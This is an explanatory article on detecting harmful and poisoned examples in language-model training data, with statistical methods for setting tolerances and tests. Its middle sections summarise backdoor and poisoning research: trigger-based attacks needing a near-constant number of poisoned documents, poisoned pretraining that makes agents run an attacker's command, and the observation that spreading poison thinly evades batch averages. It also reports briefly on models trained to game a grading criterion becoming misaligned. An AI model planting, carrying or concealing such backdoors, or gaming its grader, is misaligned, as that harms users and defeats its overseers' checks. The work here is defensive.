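# Measuring harm in training data by batch, example, token and gradient

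## How training averages its data, and the four levels at which harm can be measured

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers train it on very large amounts of writing and then on smaller collections of questions and answers. Some of this material can be harmful, such as instructions for making a weapon or answers that comply with requests the model should refuse. Training on such material makes a model more likely to produce more of it, so developers screen their data. They can measure average harm over many training items, score each item, score the words within an item, or compute how an item would change the model. These measurements can give different results on the same data, so anyone choosing among them needs to know which harms would pass a check at one level but fail at another.

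### From tokens to an update

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The chapter *Large Language Models* in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words, where "all" gets a probability of 0.44 and "that" gets 0.08. The loss at a position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. In this example, the loss is 0.82 if the text continues with "all" and 2.53 if it continues with the less likely "that".

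Training lowers the loss by adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers its predictions depend on. There are often billions of them. For each parameter, software can compute how fast the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. The gradient is the list of these rates. A small step against the gradient makes the observed text more probable, whether or not the text is harmful.

An example is one training item. In pretraining, the first stage, it is a document, usually from the web. In supervised fine-tuning, which comes later and teaches the model to follow instructions, it is usually a prompt with its response. Trainers group examples into batches and change the parameters once per batch. If a batch holds B examples, and gᵢ is the gradient that example i alone would give, the update uses their mean:

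g = (1/B) Σ gᵢ

The new parameters are the old ones minus η g, where η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

Averaging over a batch of B examples reduces the random error in the gradient. Dive into Deep Learning's *Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent* shows that the variance falls in proportion to 1/B. Hardware also processes many examples at once far more efficiently than one after another. In that chapter's test on 1,500 wind-tunnel measurements, moving from one example per update to 100 cut the time for a pass through the data from 1.8 seconds to 0.02, with about the same loss.

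The price is that the separate gᵢ vanish into the sum. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, write the batch update as one sum over benign examples and another over harmful ones, and point out that standard fine-tuning does not distinguish the two. If ε is the harmful fraction, meaning the share of examples that are harmful, the same update reads

g = (1 − ε) b + ε h

where b is the mean gradient of the benign examples and h that of the harmful ones.

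A small ε can still have a large effect, because h can be much longer than b. Suppose a model has only two parameters and a batch contains 63 benign examples, each with the gradient (1, 0), and one harmful example with the gradient (0, 1). The mean is (0.984, 0.016), less than one degree off the benign direction. If the harmful gradient is ten times as long, the mean is nine degrees off, though ε is still 1/64. Small gradients in a consistent direction also add up over many batches. Nguyen and colleagues held the harmful share of a set of maths problems at 20% and found that safety got worse as the set grew, so the share alone does not determine the damage.

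### Averaging by token or by example

The formula leaves one choice open, which is how to combine token losses when examples differ in length. With example averaging, the trainer takes the mean loss within each example and then the mean of those means, so every example has weight 1/B. With token averaging, the trainer adds up the losses of all tokens in the batch and divides by their number N, so an example of T tokens has weight T/N. (The update is still a mean of B terms, but each gᵢ then carries a factor for the length of its example relative to the batch's average.)

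If a batch contains a 20-token refusal and an 800-token harmful answer, example averaging gives each half the weight, while token averaging gives the harmful answer 800/820, or 97.6%. This difference affects a common defence, in which the provider mixes refusals into risky data. At these lengths, adding one refusal for every harmful answer gives the refusals half the weight under example averaging but only 2.4% under token averaging. Any figure for "the harmful fraction" also needs a unit, since this batch is 50% harmful by example and 97.6% harmful by token.

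Both rules are in use. The textbook chapter averages over all the tokens in a batch. Hugging Face's *Gradient accumulation*, a documentation page for a popular training library, describes a trainer that divides the loss by the number of tokens to be predicted, provided that a custom loss function accepts that count. *LongWriter* (2024), a project to train models that write very long texts, switched to token averaging after example averaging gave poor results on tasks with long outputs. *LLaDA2.0-Uni* (2026) rejects both rules on the grounds that long sequences dominate under token averaging and example averaging encourages brevity. It instead scales each example by the inverse square root of its number of predicted tokens. For the refusal and the harmful answer above, that would give the answer 86% of the weight.

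The same choice arises in reinforcement learning, where a model generates responses and training strengthens the ones that score well. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example with two responses of 5 and 10 tokens, whose total losses are 14 and 19. The batch loss is 2.35 when averaged by example and 2.2 when averaged by token. Although these results are close, averaging by example gives each token in the shorter response twice the weight of each token in the longer one. *DAPO* (2025), a reinforcement learning system, switched to token averaging partly because example averaging didn't effectively penalize gibberish and repetition in overlong responses. These projects chose their averaging rules with output length and quality in mind, but the rules also determine how much weight harmful answers get.

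### How dilution works

Dilution happens when harmful material is mixed with so much ordinary material that it makes up only a small share of the quantity being measured. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 tokens in an example are harmful, or 5%. If the example is in a batch with 63 harmless examples of the same length, those 50 tokens are only 0.078% of the batch's 64,000 tokens.

A perfect detector would score each harmful token 1 and every other token 0, giving the example a mean score of 0.05 and the batch a mean of 0.00078. A real detector is noisier. If it gives harmless tokens 0.01 on average, the harmful tokens raise the example's mean from 0.010 to about 0.060, which is hard to overlook. They raise the batch's mean from 0.0100 to 0.0108, and ordinary variation between batches could easily be larger than that.

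### Fine-tuning services and guardrail models

Much of the research on this problem assumes a fine-tuning service. A customer uploads examples, and the provider uses them to train a model that it has already trained to refuse harmful requests. The customer then gets access to the result. According to *Surgery* (2026), the provider carries the whole responsibility for safety because it also hosts the finished model. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) considers uploads in which the harmful fraction ranges from 100%, for a customer who intends abuse, to below 5%, for one who includes risky material without knowing it. Even a few harmful examples can weaken a model's refusals.

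The market for these services is changing. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its self-serve platform closed on May 7, 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and even active customers cannot start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines, became generally available in December 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Customers can use it to fine-tune the company's first model, Inkling, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

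Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a scan of the uploaded data before training and a test of the resulting model in simulated conversations. A model that produces harmful output above an acceptable rate cannot be deployed. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a test of the finished model in 13 categories of harm, with a pass threshold for each. Tests of the finished model can detect damage from fine-tuning, but the provider may not know which examples caused it, as *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) points out.

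Customer complaints give some idea of how the data checks work. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, quotes a failure message from Microsoft's service that reports "violence (70)" and refers to line numbers, so the service evidently scores lines separately. Ayala's organisation was training a classifier and needed the flagged lines, which shows a drawback of judging an example by its content alone. In the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, an OpenAI customer quotes a message that rejects a file for containing "too many examples" against policy, or for trying to create outputs that violate it. The first reason suggests a limit on the number of violating examples in a file. The customer had already run the entries through OpenAI's moderation model at a very strict threshold, and it flagged none of them. It is unclear from the thread whether the file-level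 check was wrong or picked up something that the entry-by-entry scan had missed.

The usual tool for scoring examples is a guardrail model, a classifier that takes a prompt and a response and labels them safe or unsafe. One example is *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), built on a language model with 0.8 billion parameters. Its input contains a short definition of safe and unsafe responses, a list of 27 categories, the prompt and the response, in that order. Under that definition, a refusal is safe, but a response that refuses and then complies is unsafe. Many guardrail models give one verdict on a finished response, but HaloGuard 2.0 gives one after every token, based on the text up to that point. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a streaming version that also works token by token. Both streaming designs are meant for monitoring live conversations. Guardrail models can also screen training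 data, though they miss some harmful examples.

### The four levels

The table applies each level to the example with 50 harmful tokens, again with a perfect detector.

| Level | What the check measures | Result for the 50 tokens | What it cannot tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch or dataset average | The mean score, or the share of flagged items | 0.00078 for the batch | One bad example and the same harm spread over 50 examples |
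| Example | One score or label per item | 0.05, or a single label | A short harmful passage and mild harm throughout |
| Token | A score at each position | 1 at 50 positions, 0 elsewhere | Harmless-looking text that weakens safety and harmless-looking text that does not |
| Gradient | The change that one example would make to the parameters | Depends on the model as well as the text | Which part of the example produced the change |

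An average can answer a question about the data as a whole, such as whether one supplier's data is worse than another's, but it can't identify the harmful items. Scoring each example can, but the developer must then keep or drop each example whole, and neither choice is good when a response mixes safe and harmful passages. *Shape it Up!* includes a constructed reply to a request for a script that exploits database vulnerabilities. The reply refuses, then makes a harmful suggestion, then refuses again. When the researchers ran a guardrail model on longer and longer beginnings of this reply, the safety score rose, dropped sharply and rose again. A single verdict on the full reply doesn't record that drop, and if the verdict is "safe", training uses the harmful passage along with the rest.

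With token scores, a developer can keep an example but mask the loss on a harmful passage, so that its tokens stay in the text but contribute no gradient. Choosing which tokens to mask is hard. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, found that fine-tuning shifts a model towards unsafe behaviour most strongly in the first few tokens of a response, where a refusal would normally appear. Masking the first five tokens of every response improved safety but reduced performance on ordinary tasks. Some later tokens also showed the unsafe shift, including ones that looked innocuous. Choosing tokens by position or from a list of bad words is therefore too crude.

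The gradient level differs from the other three in what it measures, rather than in how finely it divides the data. A gradient can be computed for a token, an example or a batch, and it measures the effect of training on that text, while a content score measures what the text looks like. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, used per-example gradients because content filters struggle with data that looks benign but erodes safety. One of their tests builds on an earlier finding that models fine-tuned to write insecure code can start giving harmful answers on subjects unrelated to programming. They took 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones, and measured how well each example's gradient lined up with the gradients of such harmful answers. A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time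 for a Mistral model and 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

The connection between code and unrelated harm shows up in gradients, clearly in one model and faintly in the other. The method needs a set of known harmful answers to compare against, so someone must first decide what harm to look for. It is also still subject to dilution, because an example's gradient is a sum over tokens. Reddy and colleagues compute it over the whole document, so the signal from a harmful passage near the end is mixed with that from everything before it. An earlier method they describe uses only the first ten tokens of the response, so it leaves out a passage that starts at token 600.

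## Deciding how much harm a check must be able to catch

A check on training data needs a target, which is the smallest amount of harmful material it must catch. A developer can state this target as a percentage of the data or as a number of examples. A fixed percentage corresponds to more examples in a larger dataset, so 0.1% is one example out of 1,000 but 100 out of 100,000. A percentage makes sense if adding ordinary data weakens the effect of the harmful data, but experiments show that for at least one kind of harm it mostly doesn't.

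That harm is the backdoor, a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data with examples that link the trigger to the behaviour. Backdoors are hard to find after training because the model behaves normally when the trigger is absent.

### The same number of documents at every model size

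Earlier research assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the pretraining data, such as 0.1%. Larger models would then be harder to poison, because they train on more text and the attacker would need more poisoned documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, fixed the number of poisoned documents instead. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the text. They also trained the two smallest models on half as much text and on twice as much. They ran each configuration three times, training 72 models in total.

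The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured the effect by the rise in perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, while with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's training text and 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's. The attack worked about equally well on both models, even though the poisoned share was more than twenty times smaller for the larger one.

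Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the attack's success depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. GPT-3.5-turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, needed more poisoned examples than Llama but showed the same pattern.

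The most precise counts come from a milder test on GPT-3.5-turbo, in which the trigger made the model answer in German. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the model switched to German on over 80% of triggered prompts once the data contained 50 to 90 poisoned examples. In the largest dataset, that is 0.05% to 0.09% of the examples.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, mattered much more than the amount of clean data. In datasets of 1,000 examples, 80% success required 90 poisoned examples when the service's learning-rate multiplier was 1, but only 20 when it was 16. A provider that lets customers choose the learning rate should therefore base its tolerance for poisoned examples on the highest rate it allows.

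Souly and colleagues also fitted formulas to their results. For Llama, with n examples in total and β of them poisoned, the formula is

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

Solving the formula for 80% success gives about 30 poisoned examples when n is 1,000 and about 34 when n is 100,000. The number needed grows very slowly, roughly as log log n. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so this one is a poor guide far outside the tested range.

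A different kind of attack provides some independent support. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes poisoning that makes a model reproduce proprietary text from its fine-tuning data. When the dataset grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples with the number of poisoned examples fixed at 100, the rate of near-verbatim copying stayed between 6.5% and 7.5% in one model and between 6.0% and 6.3% in another.

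### Why dilution may not protect

A simple model of training shows how a small share can have a large effect. Suppose that every batch has 64 examples, one of them harmful, and that every gradient has length 1. All the harmful gradients point in the same direction, and the benign ones point in random, unrelated directions. Leaving out the step size and the division by 64, which affect both groups equally, the harmful gradients add up to a length of T after T updates. The benign gradients partly cancel, like the steps of a random walk, and their sum has a length of only about √(63T). The two are equal when

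T = √(63T), so T = 63

After 63 updates, the model has trained on 63 harmful examples and 3,969 benign ones, and the two groups have moved the parameters equally far. After 630 updates, the harmful examples have moved the parameters 630 units and the benign ones about 199, though harmful examples are still 1/64 of the data.

This comparison overstates the protection from dilution. If m of N examples are harmful, the harmful gradients add up to m and the others to roughly √N, so the number of harmful examples needed to match the others would rise from about 32 in a dataset of 1,000 to about 316 in one of 100,000. Souly and colleagues found nothing close to this tenfold rise, probably because a backdoor depends on how far the parameters move in the harmful direction, which unrelated gradients hardly affect. In a model with d parameters, N random gradients of length 1 add up to only about √(N/d)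 along any given direction. For 100,000 examples and 8 billion parameters, this is 0.0035, while 100 harmful examples add up to 100, so in this idealised case only the number of harmful examples matters.

Real training departs from these assumptions in several ways:

- Harmful gradients agree only in part. If the average cosine between them is 0.25, their sum grows about half as fast.
- Gradients differ in length. Nguyen and colleagues measured them at the start of fine-tuning and found that, after ordinary safety training, harmful examples had large gradients relative to benign ones. If they are three times as long, the totals are equal after 7 updates instead of 63.
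- Benign examples can push against the harmful direction. If each of the 63 benign gradients had a component of −1/63 along it, they would cancel the harmful one completely. Refusals of harmful requests might do this, but a trigger weakens their effect, because a model can learn to refuse without the trigger and comply with it.
- Gradients and step sizes change during training. An example's gradient usually shrinks as the model learns it, and many training runs lower the learning rate over time. When Souly and colleagues did so, poison placed at the end of fine-tuning had little effect.

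The simple model also predicts that how the harmful examples are distributed among batches makes no difference, since their sum is the same. Souly and colleagues tested this by resuming the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point. Each batch had 1,024 examples. In the poisoned batches, which came at every update, every second update or every fifth update, 10%, 25% or 50% of the examples were poisoned.

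At a given density, the attack took about the same number of poisoned examples regardless of how many clean batches came between the poisoned ones. But when the researchers put more poisoned examples in each batch, the attack needed more of them in total. They suggest that the model has to take a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. Putting 512 poisoned examples in one batch gives one such step, while spreading them over five batches gives five. The effect appeared only at high densities, which the researchers don't expect in realistic attacks. Still, it means that an attacker can spread the poison thinly, which hides it best from a batch average, without needing more poisoned examples.

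### Harmful examples without a trigger

In the earlier result from Nguyen and colleagues, safety got worse as a dataset with a 20% harmful share grew. The harmful examples were ordinary harmful answers with no trigger. The table gives the figures for Llama-2-7B, which they had first prepared with an existing defence called Booster. The model responds to 699 malicious prompts, and the harmful score is the percentage of responses that a moderation model flags.

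| Examples in total | Harmful examples | Updates | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 625 | 1.62% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 1,250 | 9.06% |
| 1,500 | 300 | 1,875 | 31.76% |
| 2,000 | 400 | 2,500 | 39.49% |
| 2,500 | 500 | 3,125 | 44.49% |

The number of updates follows from the 20 passes through the data and the batch size of 16. Because the harmful examples and the updates increased together, the table can't show which of them caused the damage. Another of their experiments helps a little to separate the two. With 100 harmful examples, the score was 1.62% in a dataset of 500 and 2.91% in a dataset of 1,000. More than doubling the benign data, from 400 examples to 900, gave no protection, though it also doubled the number of updates. Nguyen and colleagues propose a defence that gives less weight to examples that look harmful.

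Without a special defence, 50 harmful examples in a dataset of 1,000 raised the harmful score from 2.05% to 10.68%. Each example appeared 20 times in training, so the 50 contributed 1,000 gradients. Souly and colleagues made only one pass through the data in their Llama tests. A tolerance set from one-pass experiments may therefore be too high for a service that makes many passes.

### Cases in which the share matters

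Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) had a model write 5,000 lists of numbers under an instruction to answer only in German. Every prompt mentioned the name Michael, and the lists contained no German. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 similar lists to the training data, written without the instruction and for prompts that didn't mention Michael, the fine-tuned model answered in German on 72% of test prompts containing the name. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for as many updates had no such effect.

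The proposed explanation is that the poisoned lists always pair the task with the name, so nothing in the data shows whether the task or the name should go with German. The clean lists provide the missing contrast because they have the task without the name. Clean data worked best when it closely resembled the poison, and unrelated instruction data did not produce the effect on its own.

The same thing happened with a more worrying behaviour. The poisoned examples were answers that gamed the stated grading criterion, under a system prompt that asked for this. The model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under the same prompt, about as often as before training. When only 20% of the training set was poisoned, the rate was 15.7%. A provider that tests suspicious examples by fine-tuning a model on them alone could therefore wrongly conclude that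 they are safe.

The number of poisoned examples still mattered. In an experiment with archaic bird names, 600 poisoned examples plus clean data made the model Gemma-3-4b-it adopt a 19th-century persona in 77.3% of responses to triggered prompts. With 100 poisoned examples and the same total amount of data, the rate was 7.7%.

A low share can also protect a model, however often the examples appear. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into web text. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30% of the data or less, but about 80% of the facts when they made up 40%. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing at a share of 20%, even after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. According to Gu and colleagues, a model has limited capacity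 and uses it where it lowers the loss most, so it learns the biographies only above a certain share. This threshold falls as models grow.

The biographies may differ from backdoors because the model has more to learn. A backdoor can be a single rule, which takes up little capacity, while the biographies contained facts about hundreds of thousands of people. A low share may therefore offer some protection against a large body of harmful knowledge, especially in a small model, but relying on it for a large model would be unwise.

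A percentage is also the natural unit for a general loss of quality. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a share ε of the pretraining tokens and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The relative rise in perplexity was approximately C · ε^a, where C and a are constants for a given model and amount of training. If the loss varied smoothly with ε, a would be 2, because the corruption would shift the parameters by a distance proportional to ε, and near the minimum of the clean loss, the loss rises in proportion to the square of a small shift. The measured values of a were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time. The harm still grows gradually with the share of corrupted tokens, rather than beginning at a fixed number of documents.

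### How far the count of 250 applies

The 250-document figure applies to a simple behaviour, measured during pretraining in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Later training can weaken a backdoor. In the Pythia experiments, the language-switching backdoor faded slowly as the model kept training on clean text. In the Llama experiments, it almost disappeared when all the poison came first and enough clean fine-tuning followed. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 examples that taught the opposite behaviour, answering German questions in English, brought the attack success rate below 30%.

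More complex behaviours can take many more poisoned documents to implant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, then turned them into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. They poisoned only the pretraining data, with a backdoor meant to make the agent run an attacker's command, and tested the agents after all later training stages. A prompt counted as a success for the attacker if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. The success rate was 0% at all three sizes with 250 poisoned documents, and at most 1.4% with 2,500.

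The largest and smallest models were both trained on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1%, or roughly 500,000 documents, were poison. With the more effective of two triggers, the attack's success rate was 92.7% in the largest model and 13.1% in the smallest, so greater size made the attack easier.

One comparison suggests that the poisoned share may still matter for such behaviours. With the other trigger, 50,000 poisoned documents gave a success rate of 20.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, which trained on 40 billion tokens, but only 0.8% in the 4-billion-parameter model, which trained on 100 billion. But these were single runs, and results varied widely. At a poisoned share of 0.1%, three runs of the larger model with this trigger gave rates from 3.8% to 20.0%. Hu and colleagues show that 250 poisoned documents are too few for some behaviours, but we can't tell from their results whether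 the number needed for those behaviours stays constant as datasets grow.

### Setting the tolerance

Setting the tolerance for harmful examples as a percentage is risky for a fine-tuning service trying to prevent backdoors. A tolerance of 0.1% on 100,000 examples allows 100 harmful ones, more than the 50 to 90 that were enough to make GPT-3.5-turbo switch language. The table shows how the same percentage allows more harmful examples as the dataset grows, and what percentage would keep the number at 10.

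| Examples in the dataset | Harmful examples admitted at 0.1% | Percentage that admits 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001% |

The tolerance should also be well below the counts in the experiments, because most of those counts are for attacks that succeed over 80% of the time. By the formula for Llama, about 11 poisoned examples among 100,000 would give an attack success rate of 10%, which is still too high for a model that many people use. None of these experiments establishes a number that is safe for every behaviour, learning rate and number of passes. A provider can get a better estimate by mixing known harmful examples into data like its customers' and training on it at the highest learning rate it offers.

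The tolerance then determines how accurate the check must be. If a dataset of 100,000 examples contains 1,000 harmful ones and at most 10 may remain, the check's miss rate, the share of harmful examples it passes as safe, can be no more than 1%. If the dataset contains 100 harmful examples, a miss rate of 10% meets the same limit. A provider can also combine a limit of 10 examples with one of 0.1% and apply whichever is stricter. The percentage is stricter for datasets of fewer than 10,000 examples, and the count is stricter for larger ones.

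## Choosing between an average and a search for outliers

A developer who tolerates at most 10 harmful examples in 100,000 needs a test that can detect that few. If a guardrail model has scored every example by how harmful it looks, the developer can average the scores, which works when many examples are slightly suspicious, or search for unusually high scores, which works when a few are very suspicious.

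### A batch as a mixture

Let F be the distribution of scores among clean examples and G the distribution among harmful ones. If ε is the harmful fraction, the score of a randomly chosen example follows the mixture

(1 − ε)F + εG

If the mean of G lies Δ above the mean of F, the harmful examples raise the overall mean by εΔ. The mean also varies by chance. With n independent scores of standard deviation σ, its standard error is σ/√n, so the harm raises the mean by

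z = εΔ√n / σ

standard errors. A developer who raises an alarm above 1.645 standard errors will wrongly suspect 5% of clean datasets. To detect harm 80% of the time under that rule, z must be about 2.49, which requires

n = 6.2 σ² / (εΔ)²

The number of examples needed to detect harm grows a hundredfold each time the harmful fraction falls tenfold. If σ = 1 and Δ = 4, a wide gap between clean and harmful text, the developer needs about 3,900 examples when 1% are harmful, 390,000 when 0.1% are, and 39 million when 0.01% are.

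If m is the number of harmful examples, the formula becomes z = mΔ/(σ√n), so an average can reveal harm only if m is large enough compared with √n. With the same gap of 4, this requires about 62 harmful examples among 10,000 or about 620 among a million. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples needed for a backdoor hardly grows with the size of the dataset. A larger dataset therefore makes a backdoor harder to detect with an average without weakening it much.

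### Three datasets of 10,000 examples

The table compares both methods on three datasets. Scores are normally distributed with a variance of 1, and clean data has a mean score of 0. The standard error of the mean is 0.01. On average, about 0.3 examples in a clean dataset would score above 4 by chance.

| Harmful examples | Rise in each one's score | z of the mean | Expected number of scores above 4 |
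|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.4 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 4 | 4 | 50 |
| 5,000 | 0.1 | 5 | 0.4 |

In the first dataset, a test on the mean with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the harm only 11% of the time. If the developer instead raises an alarm whenever two or more examples score above 4, the detection rate is 99% and the false-alarm rate is about 4%.

With 100 harmful examples, either method works, but only the search identifies which examples are suspect. In the third dataset, the average clearly shows the harm, while the number of high scores is almost the same as in clean data. The harm is spread across the whole dataset, so removing outliers would leave nearly all of it.

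The threshold has to rise with the size of the dataset. Among 100,000 examples, about 3 clean ones score above 4, along with 5 of the 10 harmful ones, so the harmful ones are harder to pick out. Raising the threshold to 4.5 reduces the expected number of clean examples above it to 0.3, but it also reduces the number of harmful ones to 3.

### Single batches and spot checks

Suppose a developer checks each training batch as it arrives, and one example in a batch of 64 scores 4 higher than usual. The batch mean rises by 4/64, or 0.0625, which is only half its standard error of 1/8. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a test on the mean would detect this 13% of the time, while a test on the highest score in the batch would detect it 80% of the time.

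Many batches contain nothing to detect. If 0.1% of the examples are harmful, the chance that a batch of 512 contains at least one is

1 − 0.999^512 = 40%

so 60% of the batches are clean, and a check that passes them has not established anything about the others.

The same arithmetic applies to reading random examples. If 0.1% of examples are harmful, someone has to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful example, and must also recognise it. Reading 300 gives a 26% chance. At a rate of 0.01%, a 95% chance requires reading about 30,000. Spot checks are good for finding common problems, but they are unlikely to catch a few dozen poisoned examples in a large dataset.

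### Dilution in pooled medical tests

Medical laboratories face a similar problem when they pool samples. In 1943, Robert Dorfman described a way to screen soldiers for syphilis with fewer tests. A laboratory mixes several people's samples and tests the mixture. If the result is negative, it clears everyone in the pool; otherwise, it tests each person separately.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Burtniak, Hedley and colleagues measured how many infections pooled testing misses (*Dorfman pooling enhances SARS-CoV-2 large-scale community testing efficiency*, 2023). They mixed one positive sample with one or more negative ones and ran a PCR test, which copies viral genetic material in repeated cycles until there is enough to detect. Weakly positive samples contain little virus, so they need more than 30 cycles.

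| Samples in the pool | Positive pools detected | Detected when the positive sample was weak |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.7% | 83.3% |
| 4 | 97.9% | 91.7% |
| 8 | 97.9% | 92.3% |
| 16 | 83.8% | 40.0% |
| 32 | 81.6% | 30.0% |

The two largest sizes had fewer than 40 pools each, so their rates are imprecise. But all the losses were among weakly positive samples. Each cycle roughly doubles the material, so according to *Test Groups, Not Individuals*, a review of pooling methods, mixing s samples delays detection by log₂ s cycles, or five cycles for a pool of 32. A strong sample can still be detected after the delay, but a weak one may no longer reach the detection limit before the test ends. *A novel strategy to avoid sensitivity loss in pooled testing for SARS-CoV-2* gives the rule of thumb that dilution may do no harm if the sample contains at least s times the smallest amount of virus the test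 can detect.

Averaging scores obscures a harmful example somewhat less than mixing medical samples does, because averaging also reduces noise. In a batch of 64, the harmful example's contribution shrinks by a factor of 64 and the noise by a factor of 8, so its z falls from 4 to 0.5. If the noise did not shrink, z would fall to 0.06. Pooling samples saves a laboratory most of its tests, whereas a developer who averages guardrail scores has already computed every score and gains nothing by discarding the individual ones. Gradients are closer to the medical case, since ordinary training computes only the batch gradient and separate gradients require extra computation.

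### Higher criticism

Harmful examples can also be too few to move the average and too mild to stand out individually. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, developed a test for this situation from an idea of the statistician John Tukey. Tukey told students about a young psychologist who ran 250 significance tests and was proud that 11 came out significant at the 5% level. A senior researcher pointed out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed comparing the share of significant results with the share expected by chance. Donoho and Jin make this comparison at many significance levels and keep the largest excess. Applied to training data, the procedure is as follows:

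1. Convert each score to a p-value, the probability that a clean example would score at least as high.
2. Sort the n p-values from smallest to largest, and call the i-th one p₍ᵢ₎.
3. For each i, compute HC(i) = √n · (i/n − p₍ᵢ₎) / √(p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎)).
4. Take the largest HC(i) among the smaller half of the p-values.
5. Raise an alarm if this maximum exceeds a critical value obtained from simulated clean datasets.

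Suppose the 20th smallest of 10,000 p-values is 0.001. Only 10 p-values that small would be expected by chance, so there is an excess of 10. The formula divides this excess by the standard deviation of the chance count, about √10, to give 3.2.

The critical value has to allow for the many comparisons. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015), a review of the method, reports simulated critical values for a 5% false-alarm rate that rise only from 3.17 for 1,000 tests to 3.30 for 125,000. These values are for a version that skips p-values below 1/n. Without that restriction, a single tiny p-value in clean data can produce a very large HC(i), and the critical value for a 1% false-alarm rate is about 10 instead of about 4.

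For the three datasets of 10,000 examples, the expected counts give maximum higher criticism values of roughly 6, 60 and 4, so the test would usually detect all three. It detects the third because it also compares counts in the middle of the distribution, where slightly more examples than expected score above the clean median. The mean is still better for faint, widespread harm. If the 5,000 scores rose by 0.06 instead of 0.1, the mean would have a z of 3, while the higher criticism value would typically fall below the critical value.

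In a harder case, higher criticism does better than either the mean or the highest score. Donoho and Jin simulated a million scores, of which 1,000 were on average 2 standard deviations too high. The mean has a z of 2, so at a 5% false-alarm rate it would reveal the harm 64% of the time, compared with about 38% for the highest score. About 233 examples would exceed a threshold of 3.5 by chance, and the harmful ones add about 67, an excess of 4.4 standard deviations. In 100 simulated repetitions, the higher criticism values for data with harmful examples were well separated from those for clean data.

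The best threshold in this example is well above 2, the typical score of a harmful example. About 500 harmful examples and 22,700 clean ones score above 2, and the excess is only 3.2 standard deviations. Raising the threshold leaves fewer examples of both kinds, but the number of clean ones falls faster.

### The detection boundary

How rare and how mild can harmful examples be before no test can detect them? In their 2004 paper, Donoho and Jin write the harmful fraction as ε = n^(−β) and the gap, in standard deviations, as √(2r log n), with the natural logarithm. A larger β makes harmful examples rarer, and a larger r makes them easier to distinguish. As n grows, reliable detection is possible if r is greater than

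ρ(β) = β − 1/2, for 1/2 < β ≤ 3/4

ρ(β) = (1 − √(1 − β))², for 3/4 < β < 1

Below this boundary, every test becomes no better than guessing. Higher criticism succeeds above it, even if the developer doesn't know β or r. The likelihood ratio test is optimal when both are known but can fail if the developer guesses them wrongly. For 10,000 examples, the boundary corresponds to the following gaps.

| Harmful examples | Smallest detectable gap, higher criticism | Smallest detectable gap, highest score alone |
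|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

By this measure, the highest score is as good as higher criticism when there are 10 or fewer harmful examples. Higher criticism is better between about 10 and 100. Beyond 100, which is √n, the average begins to work as well.

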